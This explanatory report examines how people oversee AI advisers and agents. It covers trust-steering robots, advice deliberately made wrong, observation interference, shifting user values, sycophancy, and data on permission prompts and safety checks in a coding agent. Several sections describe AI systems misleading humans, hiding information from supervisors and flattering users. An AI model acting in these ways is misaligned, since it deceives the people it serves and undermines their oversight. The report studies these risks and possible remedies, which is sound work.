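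When asked which adviser they would consult, participants in 40% of cases chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. In 31% of cases they chose the one that matched both their values and their decision, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision. Agreement with their decision was therefore not what they mainly looked for in an adviser. However, the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the option that the "opposing" adviser recommended.

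The preference faded when participants picked advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and their decisions, although no adviser was a clear favourite. They could now also refuse all three, even though each reflected their values in its reasons, its decisions or both. Many people who would take advice from an adviser would not let it act for them. Participants refused all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks.

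## The robot's incentive to steer the human's choice

A robot that can predict how Ruth will respond to its advice can also choose its advice to produce a particular response. In the two-site example, the robot recommended going in at a 30% site because an empty building would probably raise her trust before she faced a more dangerous one. That robot had her weights and was serving her interests, but a robot with other weights could use the same calculation against her. Under some models of human behaviour, a robot benefits from giving advice that it calculates to be wrong.

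### A human who does the opposite

Guo and colleagues studied such a case with their "reverse psychology" model. The human follows a recommendation with a probability equal to her trust, $t$, and otherwise does the opposite. If the robot recommends protection, she uses it with probability $t$. If the robot recommends going without, she uses it with probability $1-t$. Switching the recommendation therefore changes the probability of an action by

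$$t - (1-t) = 2t - 1.$$

At a trust of 0.5, the robot's advice has no effect. Below 0.5, recommending an action makes the human less likely to take it, so the robot can make an action more likely by recommending the other one. Wrong advice at a trust of 0.22 leads to the right action 78% of the time, compared with only 67% for honest advice at a trust of 0.67.

In their version of the mission, the soldier puts on heavy protective gear instead of deploying an armoured robot. There are 15 sites, and Guo and colleagues ran each condition 10,000 times. With an accurate robot and a human who behaves this way, the average results were:

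| What the robot maximizes | Starting trust | Final trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission reward | 0.33 | 0.22 | −768 |
| Mission reward | 0.67 | 0.60 | −798 |
| Mission reward plus a bonus for gaining trust | 0.33 | 0.35 | −833 |
| Mission reward plus a bonus for gaining trust | 0.67 | 0.63 | −801 |

The scores are losses, so the team that started out distrustful did better. Its robot deliberately gave bad advice, the soldier noticed, and as her trust fell, she more reliably did the opposite of what it advised. Because a failure changes trust more than a success does, the robot could bring her to a useful level of distrust faster than to a useful level of trust.

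The bonus stopped trust from falling but made the distrustful team's score 65 points worse. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site, where the robot again gives wrong advice if trust is low.

These results all come from simulation. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but a soldier who noticed that a robot was usually wrong might be just as likely to ignore its advice as to do the opposite. When the simulated soldier started with a trust level of 0.33 and ignored advice she distrusted, a robot that wrongly expected her to do the opposite scored −809, compared with −711 for one that modelled her correctly.

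### Why distrust usually doesn't pay

Under the disuse rule, switching the recommendation to an action raises that action's probability by $t$, which is never negative. Wrong advice therefore can't make the right action more likely, and losing trust only weakens the robot's influence. Guo and colleagues conclude that a robot which assumes this rule does not manipulate the human. This is true of advice designed to backfire, but the robot in the two-site example also assumes the rule and still gives worse advice to have more influence later.

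Their result also depends on the robot treating its own threat estimate as better than the soldier's. When they made it treat her information as correct instead, it valued low trust above high trust. Trust in this model, $t$, is the probability that she follows the robot instead of her own judgement. Suppose following the robot leads to a loss of 3 units at a site, and her own choice leads to a loss of 2 because she has heard something the drone missed. The expected loss is then $2+t$, which falls from 2.67 to 2.22 when trust falls from 0.67 to 0.22.

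Such a robot benefits from looking unreliable because it has to recommend one action or the other at every site and has no better way to make the human rely on her own judgment. If it could tell her that her information is better than its own, it would not need to fail on purpose.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Guo and colleagues put "manipulate" in quotation marks, and the word has no settled definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four ingredients that definitions draw on:

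- Incentive: influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system can be understood as planning how the influence will serve some goal.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does, believes or wants.
- Harm: she would have been better off without the influence.

On their account, influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but does not agree. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs, but people can also manipulate with true statements, such as by telling a friend about recent crashes to keep her off a plane.

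*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because a guilt trip can work openly. That is a fair point about people, but an adviser like Ruth's can steer her mostly because of what she doesn't know about its reasons.

At a site with a 20% chance of a threat, Ruth's expected loss is 1.6 units if she goes in and 2.0 if she deploys the armoured robot. Three robots might all recommend going in. The first informs her by reporting the 20% chance and recommending the action that is better by her weights. The second tells her that the army needs the town by nightfall and urges her to care more about time. This is persuasion, because she can see what the robot is trying to change and can refuse. The third recommends going in because the building is probably empty and a success will make her more likely to follow its advice later, at a site where its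 weights conflict with hers. It doesn't tell her this reason.

The third robot is manipulating her, even though its advice is good at this site. Manipulation here means choosing advice for its effect on her later responses and hiding that reason from her. One way to detect it is to change the facts and see whether the advice changes. At a 30% site, the informing robot would switch to recommending protection, while the third might still recommend going in.

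The definition deliberately does not require harm. In the two-site example, the robot manipulates Ruth under this definition even though it saves her 0.09 units by her own weights. She might forgive it, but she can't decide whether to unless she finds out what it did.

### Robots that exploit trust

A robot can mislead someone without giving advice. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider a human who doesn't know the robot's goals and infers them from what it does. A trusting human assumes that the robot is pursuing its goals and never trying to influence her.

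In their example, a human and a robot set a table in two rounds, and each can carry up to two plates per round. Both want more plates on the table, and each would rather the other carried them. If the human knows how little the robot minds carrying, the robot brings all four plates, and her payoff is 4. But the robot can instead bring one plate and stop. A trusting human concludes that carrying must be hard for it and brings two herself. Her payoff drops to 2, the robot's rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

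A fully rational human who is already confident that carrying is easy for robots isn't fooled, and the robot goes back to carrying everything. But even a rational human can end up with 2 if she starts out very uncertain about the robot's goals.

Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by unbalancing the pendulum so that the person would take over. People worked harder with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, but wrongly believed that the second robot's goal was not to keep the pendulum upright. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot had this goal was 5.60 for the first robot and 3.45 for the second.

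Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in physical rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. In another of their simulations, a robot that first pulled a table the wrong way reduced the value of both partners' cost functions. Misleading someone can therefore benefit her, but that doesn't show that she would have agreed to it.

### Hiding things from a supervisor

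A supervised robot has less need to change Ruth's mind, because it only needs her not to stop it. If it is about to take the team into a 70% site unprotected, it could move while she is busy or leave the threat estimate off her screen. The file deletion game showed that a robot with private information may bypass even a rational human who shares its goals.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a robot may also tamper with what the human observes. The paper defines interference as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise the same effects. It finds three reasons a robot might do this.

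One reason for a robot to steer the human's choice is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user picks from a list of available versions of a program, and only her assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't talk to her, the best it can do is delete the versions that won't work. Another reason is to find out what she wants, by making the options look different from what they are and watching which she picks. In theory, neither is necessary if the robot and the human can talk to each other, but in practice talking takes time and people misunderstand.

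The third reason applies even when communication is perfect, because it comes from human error. In one example, a command has two settings, and one is better than the other by either 1 or 7 units, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. A noisily rational user with a rationality coefficient of 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual makes her less careful when the difference is small, and she loses more from this than she gains from being more careful when the difference is large.

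Taken further, the same logic can leave the human with the final choice but no control over the outcome. In a simulated choice among five products, the best policy for an assistant whose user chose almost at random was to hide four of them, which left the user only one to choose.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy knows that the list is filtered and why, so she can still form accurate beliefs. Ruth doesn't know her robot's policy, so she may take a missing threat estimate to mean that there is no threat.

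### When the human's values can change too

The robot's weights and the human's can also come to match because the human's change. If Ruth works through forty sites with a robot that weights health and time equally, her own health weight might drift from 0.8 towards 0.5. The match would improve without the robot learning anything about her. Bhat and colleagues' learning robots assume that the human's weights are fixed, so they could not distinguish this drift from a better estimate of her weights.

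*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the system's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one scores −100 by his original values, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. A system that maximizes Bob's total reward, scoring each step by his values at the time, will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

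Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't work in every case. A misleading headline gets clicks immediately but damages readers' trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that damage into account.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding whose values should count, including the person's first values, her last values and those she would have had without the system. Every rule either rewards influence that people might object to or is too cautious. Using the first values can be unsafe because a man who longs to be a poet may hate the life once a system has pushed him into it. The strictest rule requires that every version of the person prefer the system's behaviour to inaction, and in one of the paper's examples only inaction passes.

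Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, they propose that robots should deliberately shape people's trust, expectations and comfort, for example by slowing down to win back a wavering user. They acknowledge that a robot can also do harm by the same means, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They argue that designers can restrain this influence only if the robot's model represents it, and they suggest limiting how fast a robot may change someone's trust and adding terms to its objective that protect the person's autonomy.

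Nobody has built these safeguards yet, and the first could backfire. Ruth's trust changes more after a failure than after a success, so a tight limit on changes in trust would make the robot less likely to recommend anything that might fail, including the armoured robot for a site that is probably empty.

### Flattery from language models

This kind of steering can also arise without a trust model or any explicit plan. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring a conversation by the values the person holds at the end, which rewards anything that wins approval, including flattery and hiding information.

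Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people in conflicts with others. Participants rated it higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they also became less willing to repair the conflict. The flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and this omission may explain part of the effect.

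In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, the Korean writer Jason Lee (2026) gives figures from the version published in *Science*. The 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of about 2,000 online posts where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the experiments, which had 2,405 participants, one exploratory measure was the share who apologized or admitted fault, which was 75% without flattery and 50% with it.

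In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people did tasks such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, consulted a model and then decided. The model's advice disproportionately supported whatever they already favoured.

These results make it harder to use trust as a measure of alignment, because people trust a flattering adviser more while its advice gets worse. It is hard to establish whether the model "intends" this, but its training creates the incentive.

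### Removing the incentive

A bonus for gaining trust discourages a robot from making itself distrusted, but it also rewards flattery.

Penalizing a robot for influencing the human works better when the robot acts under supervision than when it only gives advice. A supervised robot can search a building without changing what the human believes, so its designer can penalize changes in those beliefs and still get the work done. A robot that only advises can affect the mission only by changing what the human chooses. If it is penalized for any such change, the safest thing it can do is give no advice.

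*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more selective remedy. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate" because it is hard to write a reward for and easy to abuse. The system then scores each action as if the delicate part had followed its natural course. In the paper's example, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream, and a robot could shove him into the river. If the robot calculates its reward as though he stays on the path, shoving him gains it nothing, so it takes the long way round.

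For Ruth's adviser, the delicate part is her trust. Her choice at the current site must still be able to respond to the advice, or all advice would score the same. In the two-site example, the adviser would value the second site as if her trust were still 0.67, whatever it recommended at the first. Recommending the armoured robot then scores −4.89 and recommending going in scores −5.16, so the adviser recommends the armoured robot, which is the better advice for the first site. This leaves Ruth 0.09 units worse off than she would have been under the manipulative plan.

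The designer still needs a model of Ruth's trust to predict her choices and how her trust would naturally change. The remedy also leaves the robot's weights unchanged, so a misaligned adviser becomes sincere but stays misaligned. It only partly solves the reverse psychology problem. A robot that treats trust as fixed has no reason to lower it, but if trust is already at 0.33, wrong advice still works better than honest advice at that site. Preventing this requires a separate rule that the robot must recommend the action it ranks highest.

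A robot with no incentive to influence someone can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method for removing this incentive on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method makes a system safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, a property they call stability and consider hard to prove. Ruth's trust may not be stable in this sense, because a single honest recommendation that turns out badly can sharply reduce it.

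## How well people use the final say

Final authority protects Ruth from bad advice only if she rejects bad advice and accepts good advice. If she accepts everything, the robot's weights determine what the team does, much as SCHUFA's low scores decided most loan applications. If she overrides the robot at random, she makes the decisions but wastes good advice.

One way to tell these cases apart is to compare how often she accepts right advice and wrong advice. Suppose there are two options and the advice is right with probability $c$. If $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are her chances of accepting each kind, the team takes the right action with probability

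$$c\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-c)(1-A_{\text{wrong}}).$$

With advice that is right 80% of the time, three imaginary people would do as follows:

| Person | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Right actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Overrides a quarter at random | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Overrides mostly wrong advice | 90% | 30% | 86% |

Only the last person does better than the machine would alone. The gap between her two acceptance rates, here 60 percentage points, can be called her selectivity. The other two people have a selectivity of zero, so an override rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone uses her authority. The same calculation applies to a supervisor if "accepts" is replaced with "lets the robot continue".

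### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and lost skill

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Errors of commission are the main risk in decision support. The risk of omission is greater in supervisory control, because the robot carries on unless its supervisor notices a problem.

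Algorithm aversion is a general preference for relying on humans instead of algorithms. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review several possible explanations, including overconfidence in human judgement and a wish to control the result. In one experiment they describe, people became more willing to use an algorithm once they could partly adjust its output. Giving people the final say may therefore lead them to take more advice, a benefit that the formal models leave out.

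Even a supervisor with the right amount of trust may be unable to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and monitoring gives the operator no practice. A more reliable machine leaves her less prepared because she takes over less often. When she does, something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

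Her argument applies most directly to supervisory control. When the robot only advises, Ruth still makes every choice, which should keep her in practice, but only if she works out what she would do before accepting the robot's answer. If she spent years pressing "accept" without doing this, she would learn little more than if she had spent them watching the robot work.

### Following a faulty robot through smoke

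*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

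All 26 participants in the main analysis followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part. Two of them stayed in the room, and the researchers excluded another two for unrelated reasons.

In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

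The two groups followed the robot at the same rate whether its record was good or bad, so their selectivity was zero by the measure above. Following it wasn't necessarily foolish, since the back exit was a real way out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered whether the volunteers knew they were safe, were being polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Politeness is a less likely explanation in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), where a smoke alarm surprised 112 people and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But that robot may not have given anyone a reason to doubt it.

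This was formally decision support, because the robot pointed the way and people decided whether to follow. But standing still is dangerous in a fire, so defaulting to inaction protects people much less than usual, and a person in a hurry may take whatever advice is available.

### Nurses who rejected bad advice

Experts doing their own job were much more selective. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 24 nurses and doctors run a simulated labour ward, assigning nurses and rooms to patients. Each played four ten-minute sessions. A small humanoid robot gave spoken advice in two sessions, and a computer gave it in the same synthetic voice in the other two. Each adviser gave good advice in one session and bad advice in the other.

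The good advice came from an algorithm trained on more than 3,000 decisions by seven other nurses. For the bad advice, the researchers had the algorithm recommend the options it ranked lowest, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room.

| Adviser | Accepted good advice | Accepted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

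Selectivity was therefore about 77 points with either adviser. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, and participants accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as they did from the robot, their final say would improve on automatic acceptance when less than about 90% of the advice was right. Above that, they would reject more good advice than bad.

Bad advice would probably be harder to spot on a real ward. In the experiment, some of it was impossible to carry out, and the quality of advice stayed the same throughout a session, so participants who noticed one absurd suggestion had reason to distrust the rest. People get no such warning from a machine that is right 49 times and then wrong. The results hint at this difficulty, as participants accepted 18% of the computer's bad advice right after a session of good advice, compared with 7% in the second of two bad sessions. Gombolay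 and colleagues found a smaller, non-significant rise with the robot and suggest that its physical presence helped. The evidence for that is thin, because the computer's rise is significant only in a one-sided test.

The participants also took only about two seconds to answer. An experienced nurse can see at once that a room is occupied, so quick acceptance is not always careless. For decision support, this suggests giving the final say to people who could do the task without the machine, and letting them practice it unaided often enough to stay good at it.

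### Letting the robot assign the work

People do not always want the final say. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 participants each built a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each team had to fetch and assemble eight kits. In one condition the participant assigned all the tasks, in another the participant chose only their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in the third the robot assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three conditions.

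| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

With the robot in charge, the team finished in about nine minutes instead of fifteen. Most of the time saved came from planning, which participants did only once in each condition and might have done faster with practice. Participants also gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them.

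Participants most wanted to work again with the robot that assigned everything, although the researchers had expected them to like sharing the decision best. One dissenter wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". The preference was much weaker in a second experiment, in which a human colleague appeared to do the planning while the same algorithm secretly produced the schedule.

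Participants either planned without a proposed schedule or could not veto the robot's schedule, so the study tested neither arrangement as this report defines it. Some participants asked for the option it left out, in which the robot assigns tasks and a person can override it. The task also had one agreed goal, speed, which scheduling algorithms are good at achieving. Ruth might gladly let a robot plan the order in which the team searches buildings but still object if it decided how much danger to accept.

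### When the final say lowers accuracy

Each of these experiments covers one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly about decision support.

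They report differences as Hedges' $g$, which counts in standard deviations. The combination beat humans alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But it fell short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23. The average hides a split:

| Better performer alone | Combination compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the machine. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

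A person who couldn't tell good advice from bad could have produced the first result. If she followed the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and used her own judgement on the rest, she would be right 69% of the time. Random mixing could not have produced the second result, because its accuracy would always be between 73% and 81%. The bird-watchers must therefore have told good advice from bad to some extent. The disuse rule and the fixed adherence level both ignore this ability, at least for a single choice, so they will underestimate what a skilled human adds.

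Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for designers who hope that telling people more about each recommendation will make them selective. The type of task did matter. Combinations lost 0.27 on choices from a fixed set of options, like the soldier's, and gained 0.19 on open-ended creative work, though the gain by itself was not significant.

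AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so the human's final say now reduces accuracy on more tasks. But measuring accuracy assumes that both sides accept the same right answer. A robot with the wrong weights could judge threats far better than Ruth and still choose badly for her. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the team with the human alone makes sense when an AI system does not share human values, because letting it act alone is then not a real option.

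The human and the AI can also share the decision. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to establish a benefit. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that instead pooled independent human and AI answers on more than 2,100 medical cases.

### Merchants who overrode the software

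*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car spare parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants did so 71.24% of the time, and that this reduced profitability by 5.77%. Algorithm aversion looks like the obvious explanation when people reject most of a machine's advice.

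The average includes both good and bad overrides. Overriding raised profitability for products whose sales were growing and lowered it for products in decline. The software has less sales history to learn from for newer products, so the merchants' knowledge probably matters more for those. The retailer could therefore let merchants keep the final say on growing products and let the software decide on declining ones, perhaps with a merchant supervising.

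People can override a machine because they have information it lacks, but also because they have different goals. At the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm recommended box sizes but did not account for which items could fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use smaller boxes. Others switched to larger boxes, possibly to save themselves packing effort at the company's expense.

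When researchers changed the recommendations for the orders that workers were most likely to override, rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. So an adviser can improve results by anticipating overrides while still letting people make them.

### Never finding out that the machine is good

Experience can't always correct too much or too little trust in a machine, because people don't always find out whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), whose model Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarize, consider a person who finds out only when she acts. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, but she may not learn this if she decides against the biopsy.

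In an invented example of the trap, a doctor considers biopsies only for patients the machine flags, and orders one if the chance of cancer is at least 20%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the machine is good, meaning half of the flagged patients have cancer, and a 60% chance that it is poor, meaning only 10% do.

For the first flagged patient, the chance of cancer is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%, so she orders a biopsy. If that patient is healthy, her confidence that the machine is good drops to 27%, and the next flagged patient's chance of cancer drops to about 21%, so she orders another biopsy. If that patient is healthy too, her confidence drops to 17%, the next flagged patient's chance of cancer is also about 17%, and she stops ordering biopsies.

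Even if the machine is good, two patients in a row will turn out healthy 25% of the time. After that, the doctor rejects every recommended biopsy, so she sees nothing that could change her mind. She does this without any error of reasoning or aversion to algorithms. In reality, some missed cancers would come to light later and give her another chance to learn.

Supervisory control makes this trap less likely, because the machine's actions produce results unless someone stops them. A supervisor who always steps in early can still fall into it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the robot arm never failed, but a person who moved the wine glass herself every time could not have discovered that the arm would handle it safely. The search mission avoids the problem because the soldier finds out whether a gunman was inside no matter which option she chose.

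### Software agents that ask and agents that run

Programmers now choose between the two arrangements every day. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before each action, which is decision support, or run until the user interrupts it, which is supervisory control.

Users move towards supervision as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

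That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. An agent that does not stop for approval may also work for longer in each turn, giving users more time to interrupt. Users also made many interruptions for reasons other than catching a mistake. They most often stepped in to add missing technical context or make corrections (32%), but they also did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to go on alone (7%).

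Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who approve each step accept 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. A high rate isn't enough to show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. To find out whether people were checking, the company paid 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command.

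The testers caught dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they approved ordinary commands as often as real users do, they blocked dangerous commands only about 11 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. In 1991, Billings worried that pilots would come to consent as a formality, and these testers apparently did so within a single session.

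An automatic check that uses a separate model to block risky actions caught 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product while arguing for a change to it. The testers were not protecting their own files, so they might have read less carefully than people with something to lose. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

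In August 2026 the company made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Previously, the agent waited for the user's approval before acting, though users' refusals had rarely stopped anything dangerous. The agent now acts unless the check or the user stops it, and it goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

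The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and take longer to read. They also concern what the user wants done, which she knows better than the agent does. Whether a particular command will damage a database is a technical question, and she may not know the answer any better than the agent. Asking for her consent to the plan and supervising the steps would give her the final say where she seems most willing to use it, although nobody has measured how many of the rejected plans were bad.
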